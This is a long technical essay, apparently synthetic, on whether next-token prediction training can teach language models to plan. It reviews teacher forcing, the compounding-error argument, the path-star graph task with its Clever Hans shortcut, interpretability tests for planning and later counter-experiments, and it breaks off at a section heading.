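# Can next-token prediction training produce genuine planning?

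## Next-token training and what counts as planning

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train them mainly by next-token prediction, in which the model receives a text up to some point and learns to give high probability to the token that comes next. Researchers disagree about whether this training can teach a model to plan, meaning to decide something about a later part of a text before writing the earlier part. Some argue that the training objective itself hinders planning. Others attribute the models' failures on certain puzzles to the puzzles themselves, or point to evidence that trained models choose later words in advance.

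Suppose the first line of a rhyming couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". To write the second line well, a writer must first have its last word in mind, say "rabbit", and then find a line that leads to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways a model might complete the couplet. It might improvise, producing each word as it comes and picking a rhyme only at the final position. Or it might plan, choosing "rabbit" at the start and then choosing the earlier words to lead to it. Both methods can produce a rhyme, so the finished couplet doesn't show which one the model used. The training text doesn't show whether the poet planned either, because it gives the words from left to right with no sign of the order in which the poet found them.

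### The objective in training and in use

Let $p$ stand for the prompt (here, the first line) and $r_1, \dots, r_L$ for the tokens of the true continuation. Write $\mathrm{LM}_\theta(r_i; p, r_{<i})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the true token $r_i$, given the prompt and all the true tokens before $r_i$. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the next-token loss, averaged over the training texts:

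$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \mathrm{LM}_\theta(r_i; p, r_{<i})\right]$$

Each token contributes one term to the loss. With natural logarithms, a true token adds about 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The sum inside the brackets is the log-probability of the whole continuation, but training scores the model one position at a time, with the earlier tokens supplied.

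*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called next-token prediction. Training uses teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. If it favours "The" where the poet wrote "His", it is penalised at that position and then continues from "His". In use, the model generates text autoregressively. It has no true text to follow, so it produces a token, receives it back as input, and produces the next. A bad opening word therefore stays in the text, and the model has to continue from it.

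Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that does not foresee the word "accountant" may fail to predict the article "an" before it. This error adds to the loss at that position, but the training text then supplies "an" anyway. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself might add to the pressure to plan. Their experiments do not test either conjecture.

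### The chain-rule defence

The most tempting defence of next-token prediction is a piece of elementary probability. For any distribution over sequences,

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_L \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(r_i \mid p, r_{<i}).$$

Any distribution over texts is thus a product of next-token probabilities, however the texts came about. Imagine a poet who tosses a coin between "rabbit" and "habit" and only then writes the line. The probability that the line opens with "His" is

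$$P(\text{His}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{His} \mid \text{rabbit}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{His} \mid \text{habit}).$$

A predictor that assigns exactly this probability to the first word, and the corresponding probability at each later position, will generate the poet's couplets in the right proportions, even though it writes from left to right. So emitting one token at a time does not show that a model cannot produce planned text.

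Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this defence, but only as a claim about expressive power. The identity guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, and a model with enough memory and computation could represent them, but training may not find them. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, on a finite set of texts, and it may stop improving well short of the best setting. The average loss over the poet's couplets is lowest at exactly the right probabilities, so a perfectly successful run would produce them. But the correct probability for "His" depends on the words that might end the line, and training could instead produce a model that relies on something simpler, such as how often lines of verse begin with "His".

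The identity also doesn't specify how a model computes its probabilities. A model could give the correct probability for "His" without ever choosing one of the two end words. So, at least in principle, a model could predict planned text perfectly without doing any planning itself.

### The compounding-error argument

The best-known objection to these models concerns their use and not their training. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has pressed it for years. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

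$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no errors is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. For a 1,000-token answer, it is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix them.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His 2024 slide omitted that assumption, but by September 2025 he was presenting the same formula with it written in, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

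Critics have since challenged both assumptions. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the uniform error rate with a high rate for a few key tokens and a very low rate for the rest, and notes that models often correct themselves partway through an answer. Uneven error rates alone don't make long answers more reliable. If 10 tokens out of 200 each carry a 5% risk of error and the other 190 a 0.01% risk, the chance of an error-free answer is about 59%, the same as under a uniform rate with the same average. The paper's reply depends on its further claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If an answer ten times as long has only 20 key tokens, its chance of being error-free is still about 29%, compared with well under 1% at the uniform rate.

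How far an early error spreads may also depend on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that an error affects a later position in proportion to how strongly that position depends on the earlier one. Code depends mostly on nearby code, so the damage stays local, while one early error in a poem can spoil the whole poem. This result follows from an assumed model of how errors affect one another, not from measurements of real systems, but it implies that the couplet is vulnerable to early errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra behind the exponential formula but treats its application to real systems as an empirical question. The formula would be mathematically correct but would describe the wrong system if a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better, especially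 those with a program that checks their output.

Even if LeCun's assumptions held exactly, his argument would not show that next-token training fails to teach planning, because it begins with a model that is right 99% of the time at every position, given the correct preceding words. Such a model has already learned what a good next step looks like, including steps that require foresight. Its errors arise when it carries out the plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that an added procedure that checks the text, backs up after an error and tries again could recover a plan the model had learned.

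Bachmann and Nagarajan also prove that the two failures can occur separately. Their proof uses a graph puzzle called the path-star task, but the couplet can illustrate the idea. One model might choose each word well with probability 0.99 and sometimes go wrong because lines are long. Another might pick its opening word without regard to the rhyme and then continue fluently. The second model makes its mistake at the first word, and a longer line doesn't make it worse. They hold that no added procedure could extract a plan from this kind of model. This seems right if the plan has to come from the model, although a checker with enough retries might still find a good line by chance, in which case the checker would be doing the search.

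LeCun also claims, in the same lecture and interview, that people plan an answer before they produce it and that language models do not. This may be true, but compounding errors are not evidence for it.

### Lookahead tasks

The open question is whether training produces an accurate next-token predictor when accuracy requires foresight. Bachmann and Nagarajan call problems of this kind lookahead tasks, in which the model can get an earlier output token right only if it computes a later one first.

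Hanna and Ameisen use perhaps the smallest example of a task that requires lookahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the noun is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper", so the article depends on a noun that comes after it. Counting upward in twos requires no lookahead, since each number follows from the one before it. The couplet lies somewhere in between. Many opening words leave a way to reach some rhyme, so a fluent improviser can often find one without planning ahead. A good rhyme is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a correct "an".

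### Four tests of planning

Studies of what happens inside a model rely on at least four different tests. In rising order of strength, they require that:

1. an observer can read a later token from the model's internal state before the model writes it;
2. the model uses that information to produce the later token;
3. the information also changes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later token;
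4. the model compares alternatives before one of them is settled.

To test whether features of the coming text are readable from a model's internal activity, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from that activity. Some researchers treat a successful probe as proof of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen disagree. They point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the task requires no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a probe's success may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. The paper instead compresses internal states into a small set of codes and measures mutual information, the amount by which knowing one code reduces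 uncertainty about another. This avoids errors introduced by the probe, but mutual information is still a correlation, and the paper does not present it as a direct measure of planning.

To show that a model uses its internal representation of a later word, researchers must intervene by suppressing or replacing that representation and checking whether the model still writes the word. Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning when such a representation causes the later word to appear. Researchers can sometimes read a coming word from a model's internal state even when the model doesn't rely on that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they studied, but found only one model that relied on the information there.

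Even causal use is a fairly weak notion of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" next anyway, so it didn't choose that word for the sake of "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen therefore also require backward planning, in which the representation leads the model to write earlier words that fit the later one, such as "an" before "accountant".

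Nainani and colleagues set a similar standard that a partly automated procedure can check. They first look for a feature, a component of the model's internal activity that tends to represent one word or idea, that promotes a word appearing only later. They then weaken the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue writing from there. They count the feature as planning if the next word changes, at least one of the words in between changes, and the later word disappears. A feature that promotes "habit" but has an effect only immediately before "habit" is due counts as improvisation. A feature can meet this standard without meeting Hanna and Ameisen's, because an intervention can change words that were not preparation for anything. Nainani and colleagues partly address this by excluding cases where the altered text becomes nonsense.

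It is harder to show that models compare alternatives. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe a good planner as "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several possible futures open and weighs them before committing to one. They found that models retain information about correct continuations they do not go on to write. This does not show that the models weigh those continuations, and the finding is again a correlation. LeCun's notion of planning is more demanding still. In his proposed design, a system predicts the outcomes of possible action sequences and searches for the one that best meets an objective, much as engineers plan the path of a rocket.

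So authors who disagree about whether language models "genuinely" plan are often applying different tests. A model that settles on "rabbit" at the line break and writes toward it would meet Hanna and Ameisen's test, but it would meet LeCun's only if it had also searched among other lines. Bachmann and Nagarajan judge a trained model by whether it gets the right answer on a lookahead task, which is none of the four tests. A model could therefore fail their task and still plan its choice of "a" or "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and neither result would refute the other.

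## The case that next-token training cannot teach lookahead

In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that next-token training can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor, even when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. They attribute the failure to teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the correct earlier tokens during training. This lets the model predict the later part of an answer with a simple shortcut. Once it has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from those later tokens, so it has to learn the early token that requires foresight with almost no help from the rest of the answer.

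### The path-star task

Their main evidence comes from the path-star task, a puzzle they designed. It uses a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) connected by links (edges). Several arms of equal length lead away from a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges, then the start node, then a goal, the last node of one arm. It must write the path from start to goal.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three arms. The start is node 4, the goal is node 7, and the arms are 4-9-1-3, 4-8-2-7 and 4-5-10-6. The model might receive the edges in the order 2-7, 4-5, 9-1, 4-8, 10-6, 1-3, 4-9, 8-2, 5-10, where each edge begins with the node nearer the start. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Each example has its own arbitrary node labels and edge order, so remembering that 8 once led to 7 doesn't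 help.

The easiest way to solve the puzzle is backward tracing, which starts at the goal. Only one edge ends in 7, and it comes from 2. Only one ends in 2, and it comes from 8. The edge that ends in 8 comes from 4, which is the start, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7. A solver could also follow all three arms outward from 4 and see which one reaches 7, but that takes more work.

With either method, the solver has to work out the route before writing the first node after the start. Nodes 9, 8 and 5 are all neighbours of 4, and their arms are equally long, so only the far end of the arm shows that 8 is correct. After the first node there are no more choices, because a single edge leads outward from each later node. The puzzle therefore requires lookahead for only one decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept it easy so that a failure would be surprising.

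### The Clever Hans cheat

In training, only the answer counts toward the loss, since nobody could predict the random labels in the edge list. A model that has not learned to find the goal's arm can still do very well on the example:

| Token to predict | True answer so far | Rule that predicts it | Probability given to the true token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (nothing) | Copy the start from the prompt | 1 | 0 |
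| 8 | 4 | Guess among 9, 8 and 5 | 1/3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the edge that leaves 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the edge that leaves 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule for 2 and 7 the Clever Hans cheat. Clever Hans was a show horse that tapped out answers to sums with a hoof, stopping when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer. It gave wrong answers when the trainer was absent. In the path-star task, the cue is the true previous node. A model that receives 8 can look up 2 without having computed why the path went through 8.

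The cheat removes about 94% of the loss before the model has learned anything about which arm leads to the goal. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible labels has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, on each token, and about 18.4 on the four-token answer. With the rules in the table, the total falls to 1.10.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn lookups of this kind easily. They often develop induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it, and one induction head is enough for the cheat. Training on more data would still reward the cheat, because the lookup gives the right answer in every example.

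The shortcuts that researchers usually warn about link features of a question to its answer, as when a model guesses the first digits of a product from the first digits of the numbers multiplied, and they tend to fail on unusual questions. The Clever Hans cheat instead links one part of the answer to the next. It works only because training reveals the answer, so it fails even on ordinary questions once the model has to write the whole answer itself. In the example, the model writes 4 and then picks 9, 8 or 5 at random. If it picks 9, it then writes 1 and 3. Every step follows a real edge, but the path ends at the wrong node.

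### The indecipherable token

A model that traced the path would reduce the remaining loss of 1.10 to zero, because the prompt contains everything needed to work out that 8 is correct. The cheat therefore does not minimise the loss, and the argument needs a reason why training would stop there. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model has mastered the cheat, the first node becomes an indecipherable token, one that is very hard to learn from the remaining supervision.

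Before the model learns the cheat, the answer could in principle teach it to trace the path backward one step at a time, because the nodes read from right to left are 7, 2, 8, and the model could learn to find 2 from 7 and then 8 from 2. Once the model predicts 2 and 7 perfectly by lookup, the loss on those tokens is zero and no longer changes its parameters. The loss on the first node, 8, still does. But the goal lies equally often on each arm, so updates that favour one neighbour cancel updates that favour the others, unless the model already computes something that connects the goal to its arm.

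Getting only one step of the trace right does not lower the loss on the first node either. Suppose the model can build lookups that find a given node in the edge list and copy the token some fixed number of places before it. One such lookup copies the node at the other end of the same edge, which is what backward tracing needs, and the rest copy unrelated nodes. To get from 7 to 8, the model must apply the right lookup twice, first to find 2 and then to find 8. If it finds 2 but then uses a wrong lookup, it ends up at an arbitrary node, and its choice among 9, 8 and 5 is no better than if it had got both steps wrong.

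Bachmann and Nagarajan generalize this in their Proposition 3. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of candidate subroutines, such as the lookups above, and suppose a task requires chaining $l$ of them. Suppose also that the first $k$ tokens of the answer are sensitive, meaning that changing any one subroutine completely changes each of those tokens. Then, under certain assumptions, learning the task from those $k$ tokens alone takes time that grows at least in proportion to $|\mathcal{C}|^l$. In the path-star task $k$ is 1, because the first node is the only token left to learn from.

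With 10 candidates and 4 steps, the numbers are

$$|\mathcal{C}|^l = 10^4 = 10{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad l\,|\mathcal{C}| = 4 \times 10 = 40.$$

If training supervises every step of a four-step program, the learner can try up to 10 candidates for each step and keep the one that works, so it needs at most about 40 trials. If training supervises only the end result, the learner has to search through 10,000 whole programs. With 10 steps, the numbers grow to 100 trials and 10 billion programs. A later paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. All the wrong programs have equally bad losses, so the learner has no slope to follow toward the right one.

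The proposition makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the solution consists of discrete steps and that one wrong step spoils the result. It also assumes that the learner has no earlier experience favouring the right program and no other way to fit the data, such as memorising the graphs. The bound also describes a search over programs, whereas real training adjusts millions of continuous parameters by small amounts. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty, but experiments are needed to measure how hard the first node is for an actual model.

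Training runs in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) fit the haystack picture. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict only the first node. Accuracy typically rose to chance level as a model learned that the answer must be a neighbour of the start. It then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs. They also trained models to write out the backward trace before answering, so that every step received supervision. These models learned to solve 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

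### What happened in the experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph, with node labels drawn from 100 possible values. GPT-Mini is a small transformer with 12 layers, which they trained from scratch. GPT-2 Large is a transformer with 36 layers that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. Mamba is a state space model, which processes text through a running internal state and has no attention mechanism. The test graphs were new but had the same number of arms, arm length and range of labels as the training graphs, so the models did not have to generalise to larger problems.

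The three columns after the chance-level column show how often each model wrote the entire path correctly after ordinary next-token training. The last column shows how often GPT-2 Large got the first node right in a separate experiment where that node was the only token it had to learn.

| Arms | Nodes per arm after the start | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, first node only |
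|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

With up to 10 arms, every model fitted the training examples but scored about what it would get by choosing an arm at random and following it to the end. The pretrained GPT-2 Large did no better than the small models, and Mamba's results suggest that the problem isn't specific to transformers. Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which is called grokking. To check for this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models that needed less compute up to 500 passes through the data, but accuracy stayed at chance.

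To test for the cheat, they gave each model a random neighbour of the start as if it were the true first node. In the example, this would mean supplying 9 when the goal is 7. A model that relies on the cheat should then write 1 and 3. On graphs with up to 10 arms, the models followed the supplied arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases. This alone doesn't prove that a model cannot plan, since one that had found 8 by tracing backward might still use the cheat for the rest of the path. But the same models chose the first node correctly only about as often as chance, so they appear to have learned only the cheat.

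The results on the 20-arm graph provide little evidence about the cheat, because all three models struggled to fit even the training examples and their cheat accuracy was 0%. GPT-2 Large's score of 3.5% on that graph is also hard to reconcile with a cheat accuracy of zero, because a model must follow an arm to the end to write a correct path.

Compounding errors do not explain the results. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40.

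Others, including Noroozizadeh and colleagues, have since found the same failure. Frydenlund used 2,000,000 training examples, 10 times as many, and reshuffled the edges on every pass through the data to discourage memorisation. He trained a smaller transformer 11 times for each of four graphs, with 2 to 5 arms of four nodes each, and none of the 44 runs learned the task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also reports poor results from next-token training on four graphs with 3 or 5 arms and 30 possible labels.

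The amount and variety of data still matter when comparing methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some later studies generate new graphs for every training batch, which makes the task easier than the original fixed set of 200,000. The paper attributes part of the difference between published scores for the same methods to this choice. Even so, Frydenlund's result makes it unlikely that Bachmann and Nagarajan simply used too little data.

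### Is the first node hard by itself?

Removing the later nodes from the training targets left GPT-2 Large at chance, as the last column of the table shows. This rules out one natural reading of the argument, that the first node was easy to learn by itself but the cheat got in the way, for example by leading training into a bad region it could not escape. If that were right, removing the later nodes should have helped. Frydenlund ran the same test on his smaller model, and again every run failed.

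Bachmann and Nagarajan take this as support for their version of the claim. They hold that the first node is hard to learn in isolation and that the later nodes could have made it easier. The cheat removes the training signal the later nodes could have provided, so the model has to learn the first node in isolation. Frydenlund reports that one of the two confirmed this interpretation in correspondence.

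But an experiment that removes the later nodes cannot show that they would have helped. Showing this requires training that keeps those nodes as targets but removes the cheat. Only one of Bachmann and Nagarajan's two control experiments does this.

### Reversing the answer

In one control, the model had to write the path backwards, so the target in the example became 7, 2, 8, 4. Everything else stayed the same, including teacher forcing. The model can copy 7 from the prompt, look up the edge that ends in 7 to find 2, and continue in the same way. No token depends on a later one, so the task no longer requires lookahead.

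The results of both controls are shown below. A dash marks a graph for which they did not report reversed training.

| Arms | Nodes per arm after the start | Reversed: GPT-Mini | Reversed: GPT-2 Large | Reversed: Mamba | Teacherless: GPT-Mini | Teacherless: GPT-2 Large | Teacherless: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 9 | – | – | – | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
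| 2 | 19 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained on the reversed task were almost perfect in 13 of the 15 settings. The exceptions were GPT-Mini and Mamba on the graph with 20 arms. Frydenlund's own model also learned the reversed task, and did so in every run.

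This shows that the models can read the shuffled edge list and that ordinary training can teach them to trace a path backwards, one step per token. It also shows that next-token prediction does not by itself prevent models from learning path-star graphs, since reversed training uses the same objective and changes only the order of the answer.

The reversed results leave open whether the models could have solved the original task. In the reversed version, the model finds node 2, writes it down, receives it back as input and then finds node 8. In the original version, it has to do all of these steps internally before it writes the first node. A model might do each step perfectly and still be unable to chain them without writing anything down. Teacher forcing may fail to teach the internal calculation, or the calculation may be beyond these models, and the reversed results are compatible with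 either explanation.

### Teacherless training

The other control separates these explanations. In teacherless training, the model still has to produce the whole path in its original order, but it does not receive the true earlier nodes. In their place it receives copies of one meaningless dummy token. In the notation used for the next-token loss, with $m_{<i}$ standing for the dummy tokens that replace the true tokens $r_{<i}$, the model minimises

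$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \mathrm{LM}_\theta(r_i;\, p,\, m_{<i})\right].$$

The targets are the same as before, but the input no longer contains a cue. When the model has to produce 2, it isn't given the previous node, 8, so it cannot look up the edge that leaves 8. It has to work out every node from the edge list, the start and the goal. At inference, it again receives dummy tokens in place of its own earlier output.

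GPT-2 Large learned four of the six graphs this way, with accuracies between 97.8% and 99.9%. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph, and Mamba learned none. In most of the failed settings, the models could not even fit the training examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the objective is too hard for these models because it offers no easy way to reduce the loss.

The best evidence for this argument comes from comparing three ways of training GPT-2 Large on the graph with five arms of four nodes, using the same graphs and number of examples. After ordinary training on the whole path, the model got 19.4% of paths right. After training on the first node alone, it got 18.9% of first nodes right. After teacherless training on the whole path, it got 99.0% of paths right. Teacherless training succeeded, so GPT-2 Large must be capable of working out the first node internally. Training on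 the first node alone failed, so the later nodes must have supplied something the model needed. Ordinary training included those later nodes and still failed, so revealing the true earlier nodes must have kept the model from learning what it needed from the later ones.

Extra computation is an unlikely explanation. When the model chooses the first node, the two forms of training on the whole path differ by only one input token, which is either the start node or a dummy. The later dummy tokens cannot affect that choice.

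The order in which GPT-2 Large learned the nodes also fits the explanation, since accuracy on the same graph rose earlier for nodes near the goal than for nodes near the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer that the model first learned the node just before the goal, which takes a single lookup, and then worked back along the arm. If so, it learned one step at a time, which is the easier kind of search in the example with 40 trials. It must also have worked out most of the path and kept the result in its internal state before it could write the first node correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a substantial form of lookahead.

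Ordinary training failed for all three models, but removing the cheat helped only GPT-2 Large and, on one graph, GPT-Mini. Mamba failed with next-token training and learned the reversed task, but the experiments do not show that any objective would have taught it to find the first node. Later work has examined other ways of training on several tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also removed the cheat without changing the objective, by using branching trees in which the previous node does not determine the next one. It found that models then began to learn to plan with ordinary next-token training.

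### Limits and known exceptions

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their case as empirical and conceptual, and offer no formal proof of the general claim. Proposition 3 covers only the stage after the model has learned the cheat. It does not prove that training must learn the cheat first, or that a model could never recover. They also list several conditions under which a model could learn the first node despite teacher forcing.

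A model pretrained on path-finding problems with the steps written out may not need to search at all, because it may already have learned the complete method.

A related exception applies to tasks that repeat one step. A learner biased toward using the same subroutine throughout has to search only 10 programs instead of 10,000. This is a problem for the argument because backward tracing on a path-star graph does repeat one step. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that one could design a similar task with different steps. That would protect the general claim, but the exponential bound still doesn't strictly apply to their own puzzle unless the models lack this bias. The failures suggest that the models they tested did lack it, or at least didn't benefit from it.

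Small graphs may allow memorisation. If the training set contains every possible order of the edges, a model could learn where in the list the answer appears for each order, whatever the labels are. The smallest graph tested has 8 edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so 200,000 examples would cover almost all of them. The models still scored at chance on that graph. With 20 edges there are more than $10^{18}$ orders, too many to memorise this way.

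Short paths are also an exception, because there are few programs to search. If each arm has only two nodes after the start, the first node is the one before the goal, and one lookup finds it. Xu and colleagues have since measured where this exception ends for a small transformer trained from scratch to predict only the first node. It learned graphs with 2 to 5 arms perfectly when each arm had three nodes after the start, but stayed at chance when each had four, even with more or wider layers. The graph with start 4 and goal 7 is therefore small enough for a model to learn, while the shortest arms in the 2024 experiments were one node too long.

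The 2024 experiments did not include very large models either. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five, again on the first node alone: four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smallest learned only arms of three nodes, but the others learned arms of four, which GPT-2 Large had failed to learn from the first node. The larger Qwen 3 model and GPT-4o also learned arms of five on some graphs. The first node is therefore not indecipherable to every model on the shortest graphs of the 2024 paper, even without help from the later nodes. None of the five models learned arms of six, so greater size raised the limit by one or two nodes but did not remove it.

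Noroozizadeh and colleagues found an exception that was not on the 2024 list. They had the model memorise the edges of one very large path-star graph during training, instead of giving it a new graph in each prompt, and then tested it on arms whose full paths it had never seen. Next-token training succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to 10 steps, in some cases perfectly, even when the model had to learn only the first node of the path. The model had placed the first and last nodes of each arm close together in its internal representations, so it could choose the right arm with one comparison instead of tracing the path backward through a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the representations so that training could not rearrange them, the models failed, as expected from the search argument. So a task that seems to require many sequential steps may become easy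 if the model can store the problem in a different form.

Bachmann and Nagarajan report a related but milder effect in three-digit addition and conjecture that models trained on novels would have trouble planning a plot, but they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their critics have asked whether the puzzle itself is unusual. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees that a shortcut absorbs the supervision, but argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal that a model cannot break it into smaller parts.

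## The case that the test, not the training objective, is at fault

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the graphs the same and changed the training objective, and a large enough model then learned some of them. In two papers, Frydenlund mostly kept next-token prediction and changed the puzzle instead, and small models then learned it. By 2025 he considered the claim against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

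### Keeping each arm together

The 2024 experiments, in which all 44 runs on the original task failed, also included easier versions of it. Frydenlund ran each version with 11 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the model got at least 95% of test paths right.

In one version he shuffled whole arms instead of single edges. For the graph with start 4 and goal 7, the model might receive 4-9, 9-1, 1-3, then 4-8, 8-2, 2-7, then 4-5, 5-10, 10-6. All 11 runs learned graphs with two arms, but only four learned graphs with three, one learned graphs with four, and one learned graphs with five. When he also moved the question (the start and the goal) from after the edge list to before it, every run learned every graph. Moving the question while still shuffling single edges did not help.

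The position of the question matters because these are decoder-only models, the usual design for language models, and their causal mask lets each position use information only from earlier positions. If the question comes after the graph, the model's record of the graph can't depend on which node is the goal. Putting the question first lets the model check each edge for node 7 as it processes the graph.

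The perfect score does not show that the model can learn to look ahead. When arms stay together, the first node always appears at the same distance before the goal in the edge list, so the model can find the goal, 7, and copy the node two edges back, 8, without following the arm. Frydenlund acknowledged this in 2025. The experiment does show that the model can learn the first node despite the Clever Hans cheat.

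### What edge order does to a decoder

The causal mask also makes the fully shuffled list harder to use. If 2-7 comes before 8-2, the model can't connect 8 to 7 until it reaches 8-2, because the mask hides later edges. If the edges come in the other order, it has to make the connection at 2-7. Each case needs a different rule, and a long arm may require both.

Frydenlund tested this in 2025 with an order that rules out copying from a fixed distance. He kept each arm's edges in sequence but interleaved the arms, as in 4-8, 4-9, 8-2, 4-5, 9-1, 2-7, 5-10, 1-3, 10-6. The distance between 8 and 7 varies, so the model has to follow the arm, but it can always carry the label 8 forward from one edge to the next. With arms of four nodes after the start, the model learned graphs with two, three or four arms in every run, and graphs with five arms in three of five runs.

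This may be the clearest evidence in either paper against the strong form of Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim. Training still used the ordinary loss and supplied the true earlier nodes, and the cheat still worked. The first node still depended on the far end of the arm, yet the models learned to predict it.

Frydenlund showed in 2024 that a decoder-only transformer can represent a solution to the fully shuffled task. He wrote the solution in RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs correspond to transformers. His simplest programs, for models without a causal mask, follow an arm one edge at a time, so a longer arm needs proportionally more layers. A faster program joins neighbouring edges, then joins the resulting two-edge stretches, and so on, doubling its reach each time. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction of this kind in which $k$ layers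 without a causal mask reach $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or nine steps with six layers. But these constructions show only that suitable parameters exist.

### Models without a causal mask

If the causal mask is part of the problem, removing it should help. An encoder-only model, in which every position can attend to every other, learned the fully shuffled task. All 11 runs succeeded on graphs with two, three and five arms, and 10 of 11 succeeded on graphs with four.

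The model needed extra layers and structured samples, Frydenlund's term for copies of a training graph with a different goal. A random training set almost never contains such copies, because with 100 labels and two arms of four nodes, there are more than $10^{18}$ ways to label the graph and pick a goal. A model can therefore fit its two million examples through accidental links between particular nodes and the goal. Without structured samples, only 2 of 11 runs learned graphs with five arms.

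The encoder-only result is weak evidence about next-token prediction, however, because Frydenlund trained this model to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the answer. This training often hid the previous node, which the cheat relies on. Removing the mask also wasn't enough by itself, because another design without the mask, which used separate networks for the prompt and the answer, failed in every run at the larger size with the same training. Frydenlund could not explain why the two designs performed differently.

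His encoder-decoder model is more relevant to the dispute because it still generates the answer by ordinary next-token prediction, although it processes the graph without a causal mask. With structured samples, it occasionally learned the fully shuffled task, at best in 5 of 11 runs on graphs with three arms.

### Supervision adulteration

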